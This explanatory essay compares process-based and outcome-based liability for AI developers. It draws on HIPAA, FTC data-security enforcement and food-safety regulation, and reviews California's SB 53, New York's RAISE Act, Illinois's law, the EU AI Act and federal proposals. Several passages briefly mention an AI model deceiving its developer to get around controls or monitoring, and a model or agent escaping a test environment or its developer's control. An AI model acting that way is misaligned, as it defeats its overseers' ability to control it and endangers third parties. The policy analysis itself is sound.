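# Should AI developers be liable for failed risk assessments? Evidence from HIPAA and FTC data-security enforcement

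## What does it mean to hold a developer liable for its process rather than for the harm?

Liability is legal responsibility that a court or regulator can enforce, usually by making someone pay. Lawmakers can impose two kinds on companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). Outcome-based liability makes a developer responsible for harm that has occurred. For example, if a model helps a thief empty a bank account, the developer compensates the victim. Under process-based liability, a developer that fails to carry out a required procedure, such as a documented risk assessment, can owe a penalty even if its model harms no one.

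California, New York and the European Union have recently written process duties for AI developers into law, but US data-security law has penalised companies for poor risk assessment and safeguards for more than twenty years. That record is relevant to the main worry about process-based liability, which is that companies will write the documents and change nothing else.

### Three rules a legislature can choose from

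Outcome-based liability comes in two main forms, strict liability and negligence. Liability for a failed process makes a third option.

| Rule | What triggers it | Who must prove what | Is harm needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The developer's activity or product causes harm | The injured person proves injury and causation | Yes |
| Negligence | The developer's lack of reasonable care causes harm | The injured person proves duty, breach, causation and injury | Yes |
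| Liability for a failed process | The developer omits a required procedure or does it inadequately | Usually a regulator proves the omission or the inadequacy | No |

Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm however careful it was, so nobody has to argue about its conduct. US courts already apply a version of this to abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in a populated area. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), judges weigh how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, and how valuable and common the activity is before adding it to that group. The paper suggests that developing the most powerful models might conceivably qualify, though courts are slow to extend the list.

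Developers might also be held liable under product liability law. Selbst (2020) explains in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* that a manufacturer is strictly liable for an item that departs from its intended design. The standard example is an exploding soda bottle. When the design itself is at issue, courts instead weigh the costs and benefits of a safer alternative or ask what consumers expect. It is also unclear whether software counts as a product. Strict liability for AI would probably require legislation.

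Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. According to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it is the only kind of tort liability (liability for a civil wrong, for which the victim can sue) that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law. The injured person, or plaintiff, has to prove that the developer owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the injury, and that the law compensates that kind of injury.

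A hypothetical case from van der Merwe and colleagues shows which parts of a negligence claim tend to be hard to prove. Researchers at a company prompt a new model to write a sophisticated computer worm to learn what the model can do. The worm escapes the test environment through a hole in the company's containment and damages millions of machines. The plaintiff could establish duty fairly easily, because a company owes reasonable care to everyone whose person or property it foreseeably puts at risk. Injury is also easy to establish, because property damage counts. The parties would dispute breach, meaning whether a careful developer would have contained the test better, and perhaps causation, meaning whether better containment would have stopped this worm. The plaintiff must prove all four elements to win. Selbst notes that no theory of negligence assigns liability where greater care could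 not have prevented the harm.

Other cases fail earlier. The duty of care covers purely financial or emotional injury only in narrow circumstances, so if a carelessly built AI sales agent defrauds a customer, Ramakrishnan argues, the customer may recover nothing under current negligence doctrine. And if a criminal uses a model to help steal someone's bank password, the victim may never find out that AI was involved.

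To hold a developer liable for a failed process, a regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone was injured or that the developer caused the injury. It has to show that the duty applied to the developer and that the developer did not do what the duty required. This is easier to show when a risk assessment is missing than when it is bad, because to prove that an assessment is bad, the regulator has to know what a good one would contain.

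A skipped risk assessment can also serve as evidence in a negligence suit. Courts treat the violation of a safety statute as strong and sometimes conclusive evidence of carelessness, provided the statute was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The plaintiff must still prove an injury and show that the violation caused it. Process-based liability requires neither, because skipping the assessment is itself the offence.

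### When reasonable care requires a precaution

Reasonable care does not mean every possible care. Courts consider the foreseeable risk, the gravity of the potential harm and the burden of adequate safeguards, as AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* puts it. Judge Learned Hand turned this weighing into algebra in 1947, in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. In its modern form the test says that a precaution is due when

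B < (p₀ − p₁) × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, L is the size of the loss, p₀ is the chance of the loss without the precaution and p₁ is the chance with it. The right-hand side is the reduction in expected loss. Juries seldom see figures like these, and the formula works better as a statement of what a verdict should track than as a description of how anyone reaches one.

Suppose a safety test costs $2m and cuts the chance of a $500m harm from 2% to 1%. Expected loss falls from $10m to $5m. Reasonable care requires the test because it costs less than the $5m reduction in expected loss. A $7m test with the same effect would not be worth buying, even though it would cost less than the original $10m expected loss, because it would reduce that loss by only $5m.

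This example compares what the developer expects to pay under three rules. Its process duty is weak, and the developer can satisfy it with a document that costs $0.1m.

| Rule | Developer's expected cost if it skips the test | Developer's expected cost if it runs the test |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $10m in damages | $7m ($2m for the test, $5m in damages) |
| Negligence | $10m in damages | $2m for the test |
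| Document duty alone | $0.1m | $2.1m |

Strict liability and negligence both make running the test cheaper for the developer than skipping it. The test still leaves $5m of expected harm, which the developer bears under strict liability. Under negligence the victims bear it, because a developer that took reasonable care owes them nothing. Under the document duty, the test adds $2m to the developer's costs and saves it nothing, so the developer complies with the law by writing the document and skips the test. Expected harm stays at $10m, although the test would have cut it to $5m.

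This comparison somewhat overstates the incentive that outcome-based rules create, because it assumes the developer expects to pay for the harm. If victims could trace the harm and collect in only a fraction of cases, the test would reduce the developer's expected costs under strict liability by only that fraction of $5m. Below 40%, the test would cost the developer more than it saved. A developer without the assets to cover $500m also has a weaker incentive to test.

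Negligence also has a weakness in this example. A plaintiff normally has to show that the breach more likely than not caused the injury. The test would have prevented exactly half of the accidents, so statistics alone fall just short of that standard, and the plaintiff needs evidence about how the particular accident happened. If such evidence is available, and the developer pays only for the accidents the test would have prevented, skipping the test still costs it $5m in expected damages, compared with $2m for running it. The developer's incentive to test therefore depends on whether plaintiffs can find that evidence.

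Besides the document duty, a statute could impose a process duty to run the test itself, but someone would have to know which test to require.

### Management-based regulation

The usual reason for telling companies to assess their own risks is that regulators often don't know what those risks are. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) named this approach and distinguished it from two more familiar ones by the stage of a firm's work at which the regulator steps in. Prescribed controls ("technology-based regulation") apply to what the firm does, such as the equipment it installs or the steps it follows. Performance targets apply to the result and leave the method to the firm. Management-based regulation applies to the planning, so the firm must analyse its own risks and plan for them, but it chooses the measures.

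A prescribed control might require an AI developer to run a specific test before release. A performance target might cap the rate at which a model complies with dangerous requests. A management-based rule would require the developer to work out how its model could cause serious damage, decide what to do about that, write down the reasoning and keep checking. Process-based liability is the liability a firm faces for breaking a management-based rule.

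Food safety is a well-developed example. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) began to require meat and poultry plants to adopt a system called hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP). A plant charts every stage of production and identifies what could go wrong at each. It then picks the points where it can eliminate or reduce a hazard, sets a limit for each, monitors them, keeps records and plans what to do when a reading falls outside its limit. USDA inspectors review the plan and the records and watch the work, but the department does not choose the control points or dictate the plant's procedures.

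Coglianese and Lazer argue that this approach makes most sense where prescribed controls and performance targets fail. Prescribed controls suit an industry with similar firms and stable technology, while performance targets suit problems whose results a regulator can measure cheaply. Meat processing fits neither description very well, because plants differ a great deal, inspectors cannot see or smell microbes, and laboratory results may arrive after the meat has shipped. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) make the same case for AI. Models differ in design and training, one model can serve many purposes, and the developer knows far more about it than any outside agency. They concede that firms may "go through the motions" unless someone audits them.

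Whether firms plan and follow through depends partly on their incentives, which Coglianese and Lazer describe in a simple model. A firm first decides whether to plan, at a cost Cp, and then whether to carry out the plan, for a payoff M. M is negative if carrying out the plan costs the firm more than the firm itself gains. The regulator sets two expected penalties: P₁ for not planning, and P₂ for planning without following through.

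If M is positive, P₁ can be enough on its own. The regulator pushes the firm to study the problem, and the firm discovers a change that saves it money and makes it out of self-interest. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals relies on this by requiring firms to plan reductions but not to carry out the plans. In one survey, about 80% of facilities reported implementing at least some of the projects they had identified. If M is negative and planning doesn't pay for itself either, the regulator has to enforce both planning and implementation. Coglianese and Lazer think this is probably the most common situation.

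The $2m test belongs there. The developer faces no damages, so it gains nothing from the test and M is −$2m. Cp is $0.1m, the cost of the document. If P₂ is zero, the developer writes the document and skips the test. To get the test done, the regulator needs a P₂ above $2m. It also needs a P₁ above $2.1m, because otherwise it is cheaper for the developer to skip the planning as well. These are expected penalties, meaning the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If the regulator would notice a missing test one time in ten, the fine for skipping it has to exceed $20m.

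That chance depends on the regulator's staff and skill, and the early history of HACCP is discouraging. The Food and Drug Administration, which ran a similar programme for seafood, could inspect fish processors only once a year. In about half of its visits, the product line it had come to see was not running, so the inspector read paperwork. The USDA had inspectors in every meat and poultry plant, but they could generally judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good. When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000–01, it found significant violations in 44. In 42 of those, the hazard analysis, which is the plant's risk assessment, was incomplete.

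### Why data security is a useful comparison

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) protects medical information in the United States. Its Security Rule requires hospitals, health insurers and the firms that handle data for them to conduct a risk analysis, an "accurate and thorough" assessment of the risks to electronic health information. The Office for Civil Rights (OCR), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, enforces the rule and can penalise an organisation for a missing risk analysis without proof that any patient was harmed.

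The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, polices data security in most other industries. It relies mainly on a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which it has used against companies whose safeguards it did not consider reasonable. Most of these cases end without a trial in a consent order, a settlement that binds the company to certain duties, often for twenty years. Many orders also require a third party to assess the company's security programme periodically.

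Data security resembles AI in the ways that make management-based regulation attractive. Attackers change their methods, much as models gain new abilities, so a fixed list of safeguards becomes outdated. A hospital or a retailer knows its own systems far better than a federal agency does. The legal standard in both settings is "reasonable". Reasonable security means safeguards that suit a firm's size, data and risks. Since there is no set list, the standard leaves much the same room for argument as reasonable care in negligence. Selbst counts data security among the fields that negligence law or something analogous to it governs.

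### Two hypotheses, and what would tell them apart

One hypothesis is that process duties improve safety because firms that have to look for risks find and fix some they had missed, and then have fewer or less serious incidents. The rival hypothesis is that process duties mostly produce paperwork because firms adopt the visible form of the required practice but work as before, which is known as symbolic compliance.

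Process duties would lead to many risk assessments whether they improved safety or mostly produced paperwork, so counting the assessments on file can't show which is happening. Fines for missing documents don't help much either, since they show only that the regulator enforces the duty. What happened after the assessments is better evidence. If process duties improve safety, firms should make changes they would not otherwise have made, such as encrypting laptops or closing old accounts, and their incident rates should fall relative to those of similar firms not subject to the duty. If the duties mostly produce paperwork, different firms' assessments should look alike, the same known risks should reappear every year, and the two groups' incident rates should not diverge.

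The comparison with similar firms matters because harm can fall for reasons other than a planning rule. After HACCP took effect, the USDA found *Salmonella* less often in meat and poultry, by roughly 10% to 60% depending on the product, and the combined incidence of seven major bacterial food infections fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Contamination thus fell even while firms were producing faulty hazard analyses. But Coglianese and Lazer warn that these are before-and-after figures and may have other causes. In Massachusetts, the use of toxic chemicals fell by 41% and toxic emissions by 87% between 1990 and 1999, a better record than the national average. But many New England states without a comparable programme also beat the national average on emissions. Coglianese and Crum cite later studies that associate planning rules with less toxic air pollution and less foodborne illness, so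 the optimistic hypothesis has real support outside data security.

Each hypothesis could also be true of some firms. A duty to plan is likely to change a firm's practices if planning reveals fixes that pay for themselves, but to produce only paperwork if the fixes are costly and nobody checks. An average across all firms might hide this difference.

Data security has its own measurement problems. A breach enters the statistics only after someone detects and reports it, so a firm that improves its monitoring may appear to become less secure. Investigations also often begin with a breach, so enforcement files contain a disproportionate number of failures. Even a hundred cases of hospitals with missing or worthless risk analyses would provide little evidence about the hospitals that did the analysis, fixed what they found and never came to the regulator's attention.

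## What risk-assessment duties do AI developers owe today, and who can enforce them?

As of December 2026, California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act require developers of the most capable AI models to assess and manage very large risks. New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law take effect on 1 January 2027, but the main duties in the Illinois law don't apply until 2028. All four laws make developers liable for failing to follow required processes, and none gives victims a new right to sue for harm.

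| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Duties from 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Who owes the main duties | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ training operations and revenue above $500m | Same as California | Same as California | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
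| Main duties | Publish a risk framework and follow it; summarise risk assessments for each new model | Same, with the framework "in detail"; file a disclosure statement | Same as California, plus a yearly outside audit and a disclosure statement | Test the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; secure the model; keep documentation |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
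| Maximum fine | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m per repeat violation | $1m, then $3m per repeat violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
| Who can seek it | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission |
| Must harm occur? | No | No | No | No |

### California: write a framework, then follow it

SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The statute calls them "frontier developers" (AGORA's archived copy, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of the duties fall only on large frontier developers, which had more than $500m in revenue in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue.

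The law concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly. The developer's model would have to contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1bn of property damage, in a single incident. It would have to do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. Using a model to empty one bank account would fall far outside this definition.

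Each large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" on its website. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters, including how it decides when a model is dangerous enough to need safeguards, which safeguards it applies, how it reviews them before release, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. It must also cover risks from models the company uses only internally. The company must review the framework at least once a year. It can change the framework at any time, but it must publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.

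The developer must "implement" and "comply with" the framework as well as publish it. When it releases a new model, a large developer publishes summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. A smaller frontier developer publishes a report with items such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but no risk assessment.

Developers must send some information to the state's Office of Emergency Services, where it stays out of public records. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery. If an incident puts lives in imminent danger, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most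 kinds of reportable incident involve actual harm, such as a loss of control that injures someone. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

The Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1m per violation if it

- fails to publish or send a compliant document,
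- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its own compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith,
- fails to report an incident, or
- fails to comply with its own framework.

Smaller frontier developers owe some of the duties, but the penalty clause does not cover them. The Office of Emergency Services cannot fine anyone. Among private people, the law gives a right to sue only to employees who work on critical safety risks and suffer retaliation for reporting a danger or a violation.

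A poor risk assessment is not on that list. HIPAA requires the risk analysis to be "accurate and thorough", whereas SB 53 requires the developer to describe its approach to assessment and then follow that description, so a company that writes detailed commitments takes on more legal risk than one that writes vague ones. The Attorney General could argue that a framework with a single vague sentence on each of the ten matters is not a "compliant document", but the statute provides few standards for judging whether such a sentence is adequate.

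The fines are also small. Suppose a developer's framework promises the $2m safety test from the earlier example and the developer skips it. Even if the Attorney General were certain to find out and win the maximum penalty, one violation would cost $1m, so skipping the test would still save $1m. If the developer also claimed to have run the test, the false statement would be a second violation, raising the maximum to $2m, the same as the cost of the test. The statute doesn't define what counts as one violation, so the Attorney General might count them in a way that produces a larger total. Bad publicity could also hurt the developer. But a company that never promised the test would owe no fine for skipping it.

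### New York and Illinois: the same core, with more supervision

New York and Illinois copied most of this design. The New York and California frameworks are nearly identical, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a law firm's comparison, calls them identical. However, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that gave the RAISE Act its final form, requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each of the ten matters, while California asks only how the developer "approaches" them. This difference could matter if the Attorney General challenges a vague framework.

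The bigger difference is that New York is creating a regulator, an office within its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office, identifying their owners and contacts, and they share its running costs. The office can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file. It can also write rules to implement the act and consider further reporting requirements, so it could in principle spell out what an adequate framework contains. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power. New York's Attorney General still enforces the main duties, and can seek up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for each later one.

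Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's AI safety law on 6 July 2026. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, it goes further than the California and New York laws by requiring large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor has access to unredacted documents, though the developer can require it to read them on site and can restrict copying and note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

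The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's transparency and framework duties, explains any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls. The auditor does not have to decide whether the framework would keep a dangerous model from causing a disaster. USDA inspectors faced much the same limit with meat plants' HACCP plans. An Illinois audit should still catch a developer that promised a test and never ran it, which an attorney general would otherwise struggle to discover because the evidence is inside the company. A developer that fails to commission the audit also violates the act.

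In Illinois, the disclosure statement and whistleblower rules take effect in January 2027, and the framework and audit requirements follow in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm expects the three states' laws together to act as a de facto national standard, since developers offer the same models everywhere.

None of these laws is a safe harbour, meaning a rule that reduces or removes liability for a firm that followed a stated practice. Each provides that its duties add to those under other law, so a developer that fully follows its framework can still face a negligence suit after an accident. The New York and Illinois acts state that they create no private right of action, so a victim would have to sue under ordinary tort law and could at most try to use a violation of the act as evidence of carelessness.

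### The European Union: a duty to assess and reduce the risk

The EU's AI Act states the duty more directly. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke unwanted behavior. Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. Article 53 separately requires technical documentation. The duties apply to any company that puts its model on the EU market, wherever it is based.

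Systemic risk under the EU AI Act is broader than catastrophic risk under the American laws. It includes foreseeable large-scale effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has the capabilities that create such risk. That threshold is a tenth of the American one, and the act sets no minimum revenue. A provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold.

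Providers can rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. The code's safety chapter, finished in July 2025, calls for a framework, a risk assessment and a report on each model, all documents that an American lawyer would recognise. Because the framework is a means of meeting the legal duty and does not replace it, the Commission can find that a provider followed its own procedures and still failed to assess or mitigate a systemic risk properly, whereas California's Attorney General has no equivalent claim.

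The Commission alone enforces these duties. It can request documents, demand access to a model to evaluate it, and require a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Companies that build products on a model can complain to the Commission, and an independent scientific panel can alert it to a risk. The Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently, but it does not have to find that anyone was harmed.

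A provider with €1bn in worldwide turnover could face a fine of up to €30m. If its test cost €2m, a one-in-ten chance of paying the maximum would make skipping the test more expensive, on average, than running it. The American fines do not rise with company size. For a first violation, they come to at most 0.2% of revenue for the smallest developer subject to them, and a smaller share for larger developers.

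The AI Act leaves compensation to other laws. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and lets people claim compensation for injury or property damage caused by a defect without proving fault. Member states must apply it to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. European developers will therefore have process-based liability to the Commission and a form of strict liability to injured people, under separate laws with different coverage.

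### How reasonable care dropped out of the American laws

California legislators first passed a different design, SB 1047, in 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100m. The bill required developers to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500m in damage from a cyberattack. It also required them to write a safety and security protocol, assess the model before release, hire an outside auditor and be able to shut the model down.

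Under SB 1047, how well a developer carried out its process duties would have helped determine whether it had met its duty of care. A court would have considered the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer had implemented it, how it compared with other developers' protocols, and how rigorously the developer had investigated its risks. A weak protocol could therefore have counted against a developer even if the developer followed it fully.

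SB 1047 also tied penalties to both process and outcome. Its largest penalties applied to violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that created an imminent threat to public safety. For these, the Attorney General could seek up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation. If that computing power cost $100m, the maximum penalties would be $10m and $30m. The Attorney General could also seek damages.

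Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. According to *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), by the technology trade group CCIA, the objection was that the bill was too broad and paid too little attention to actual risk. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, left developer liability out of his 2025 bill, SB 53. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the turn toward transparency as partly a response to the fight over the earlier bill.

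The idea of due care survives in SB 53 only in the legislature's opening findings, which nobody can enforce. There the legislature says that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. Legislators narrowed even the transparency duties. According to a California Legislature analysis, late amendments limited the framework duty to large developers, removed some harmless events from the list of reportable incidents and lowered the maximum penalty from $10m.

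New York similarly narrowed its RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited the release of models that posed certain risks. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* puts that version's maximum penalties at $10m for a first violation and $30m for repeats. It covered companies based on what they spent on training, so it would have applied to a well-funded laboratory with no revenue. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the condition that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 removed the prohibition, cut the maximum fines by 90% and adopted California's $500m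 revenue threshold.

Both states dropped a rule about how dangerous a model may be, or how careful its developer must be, in favor of one requiring developers to follow their own published plans. The new rule is easier to enforce in one respect, because a prosecutor can compare what a company promised with what it did, without having to persuade a court what a careful developer would have done. But it also lets the company write the standard it has to meet.

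Colorado's 2024 AI Act combined reasonable care with process in another way. It addressed a different risk from the frontier laws, which was discrimination by systems that help make important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or housing. Developers of those systems had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable algorithmic discrimination. A developer that supplied the required documentation and disclosures was presumed to have used reasonable care, but the Attorney General, who alone could enforce the act, could rebut that presumption with evidence of carelessness. Unlike SB 53, the act gave developers a legal benefit for their paperwork without making it a complete defence. The legislature later postponed the start date from February to June 2026, and the 2024 text is more useful as a model for connecting reasonable care with process than as a guide to what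 Colorado developers owe now.

### What Congress might add

Congress has not enacted a federal version of these duties. The early proposals of 2026 resembled the state laws but would have displaced them. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the draft would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would have barred states for three years from regulating AI model development. In *Congress Should Do Something*, the legal scholar Charlie Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework so far but judged that, as written, the block on state law made it worse than nothing.

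OpenAI also published a blueprint that month for what it called "reverse federalism", which would write recent and pending state laws into federal law, as Khan (2026) explains in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists its main requirements as model cards (public descriptions of a model), risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments, with heavier duties for larger developers. These are all process duties. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September.

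A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers leaked in October. It used the familiar thresholds of 50 deaths or $1bn in damage, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* reported that it would in effect leave the Commerce Department as the only agency able to stop a model. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to block a dangerous release than it already was. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic then promised revisions. In November the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a tougher plan in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". It included mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training.

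By 4 December, three other, more ambitious bills were under consideration. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | What it would add | Kind of liability |
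|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised by Trahan | Bill; Obernolte has not formally joined the new version | Evaluation by independent verification organisations, with no binding federal safety standards | Process |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Bill | Approval before a developer can release an advanced model | Process, in the form of a licence |
| SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Discussion draft with one Republican sponsor | Government evaluators inside companies, binding safety standards, and liability for what models do | Both |
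| Amodei's plan | Published outline | Mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block training | Process |

The MONITOR Act changes when the developer has to satisfy the regulator. Under SB 53, a company publishes its assessment and releases the model, and the Attorney General may sue later. Under a licence, an inadequate assessment can keep the model off the market, and a delayed release would probably matter more to most developers than a $1m fine. The drawback is that the regulator, or the verification organisation it relies on, must be able to tell a good assessment from a bad one before each release.

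Of the three, Hashim and colleagues describe only the SAFE AI Act as making developers pay for harm. It would hold a developer liable for unintended actions that its model takes against third parties. This would clearly cover an AI agent that broke out of a test and damaged another company's servers. It would probably not cover a criminal's deliberate use of a model to write malware, because the user would have intended the harmful action. This would be strict liability unless victims also had to prove carelessness, in which case it would be a form of negligence.

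The sponsors published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), followed by a discussion draft. Under the draft, the Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the draft in early 2027, the new federal duties would begin well after the Illinois audits.

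The executive branch is already acting without a statute. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's approval system as effectively a formal version of what the Trump administration does now. A White House body called the SI Force has also given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, a year before Illinois requires them to.

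## What does HIPAA require, and how has its regulator enforced it?

HIPAA's Security Rule dates from 2003, and most of the organisations it covers had to comply by April 2005. These "covered entities" include health insurers, most health care providers and the clearinghouses that process claims. Since 2013 the rule has also applied directly to business associates, the firms that handle patient data for them. Unlike California's SB 53, the rule sets a standard for the quality of an organisation's risk analysis. It also requires the organisation to act on the results.

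OCR, which has enforced the rule for the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) since 2009, can therefore penalise an organisation for a bad risk analysis as well as a missing one. It has seldom made organisations pay, and has usually done so after a breach.

### From risk analysis to safeguards

eCFR's *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information*, the current text of the rule, first requires an organisation to conduct an "accurate and thorough" assessment of the risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the electronic health information it holds (45 CFR 164.308(a)(1)(ii)(A)). The organisation has to consider how the data might be read without permission, corrupted or made unavailable. The next clause requires it to manage those risks with security measures "sufficient to reduce risks and vulnerabilities to a reasonable and appropriate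 level".

The rule then lists safeguards and labels many of them either "required" or "addressable". Required ones include data backups, a unique name or number for each user and a policy for disposing of old hardware. Encryption, automatic logoff and procedures for ending a former employee's access are addressable. An organisation must assess whether an addressable safeguard is reasonable and appropriate in its own environment and, if so, adopt it. Otherwise it must write down why not, and adopt an equivalent measure if that would be reasonable.

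When choosing its measures, the organisation must consider its size and capabilities, its existing technology, the cost of the measures, and the probability and "criticality" of the risks. Learned Hand's formula for negligence also uses cost, probability and severity, so a hospital that decides against encryption is in effect writing its defence to a negligence claim before anything has gone wrong.

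The organisation must keep its documentation for six years, review it periodically and update it when its systems or operations change.

HHS guidance sets out what a risk analysis must contain, whatever method the organisation uses. Take a clinic whose doctors carry laptops home. The clinic first has to find all the places where it keeps patient data, including the laptops, the office server and the company that does its billing. It then

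- records the threats it can reasonably anticipate (a thief) and the weaknesses they could exploit (no encryption),
- checks which protections it already has and whether they work,
- estimates how likely each threat is and how much damage it would do, and
- assigns each combination a level of risk and lists what it will do about it.

An analysis that covered only the main medical-records system would fail, because the duty extends to all the electronic patient data the clinic holds.

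This leaves the clinic a lot of discretion. It can express likelihood in words or numbers and choose the format. The rule sets no schedule for repeating the analysis, and the guidance has examples of organisations that do it every year and others that do it every three years. No single method guarantees compliance, according to the guidance, so the clinic cannot be sure its analysis is good enough until OCR looks at it, which may never happen.

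The Security Rule provides for both of Coglianese and Lazer's penalties, P₁ for failing to plan and P₂ for failing to carry out the plan. Their size in practice depends on how often OCR investigates and how much it collects.

### How a case begins and what it can cost

OCR can open an investigation after a complaint, a breach report, an audit or a news story. Organisations must report breaches of unsecured patient data to HHS, and OCR's practice is to investigate every reported breach that affects 500 or more people. Most investigations that find a problem end with advice or a voluntary correction. In more serious cases OCR usually negotiates a settlement, in which the organisation pays a sum without admitting wrongdoing and accepts a corrective action plan that OCR monitors. If the two sides cannot agree, OCR can impose a civil money penalty, which the organisation can challenge before an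 administrative judge and then in court.

Congress set four penalty tiers in 2009, based on how blameworthy the organisation was. The table shows the amounts before adjustment for inflation, with the yearly caps HHS has applied since 2019.

| Culpability | Minimum per violation | Yearly cap for violations of the same provision |
|---|---|---|
| Did not know, and could not reasonably have known | $100 | $25,000 |
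| Reasonable cause, without wilful neglect | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| Wilful neglect, corrected within 30 days | $10,000 | $250,000 |
| Wilful neglect, not corrected in time | $50,000 | $1.5m |

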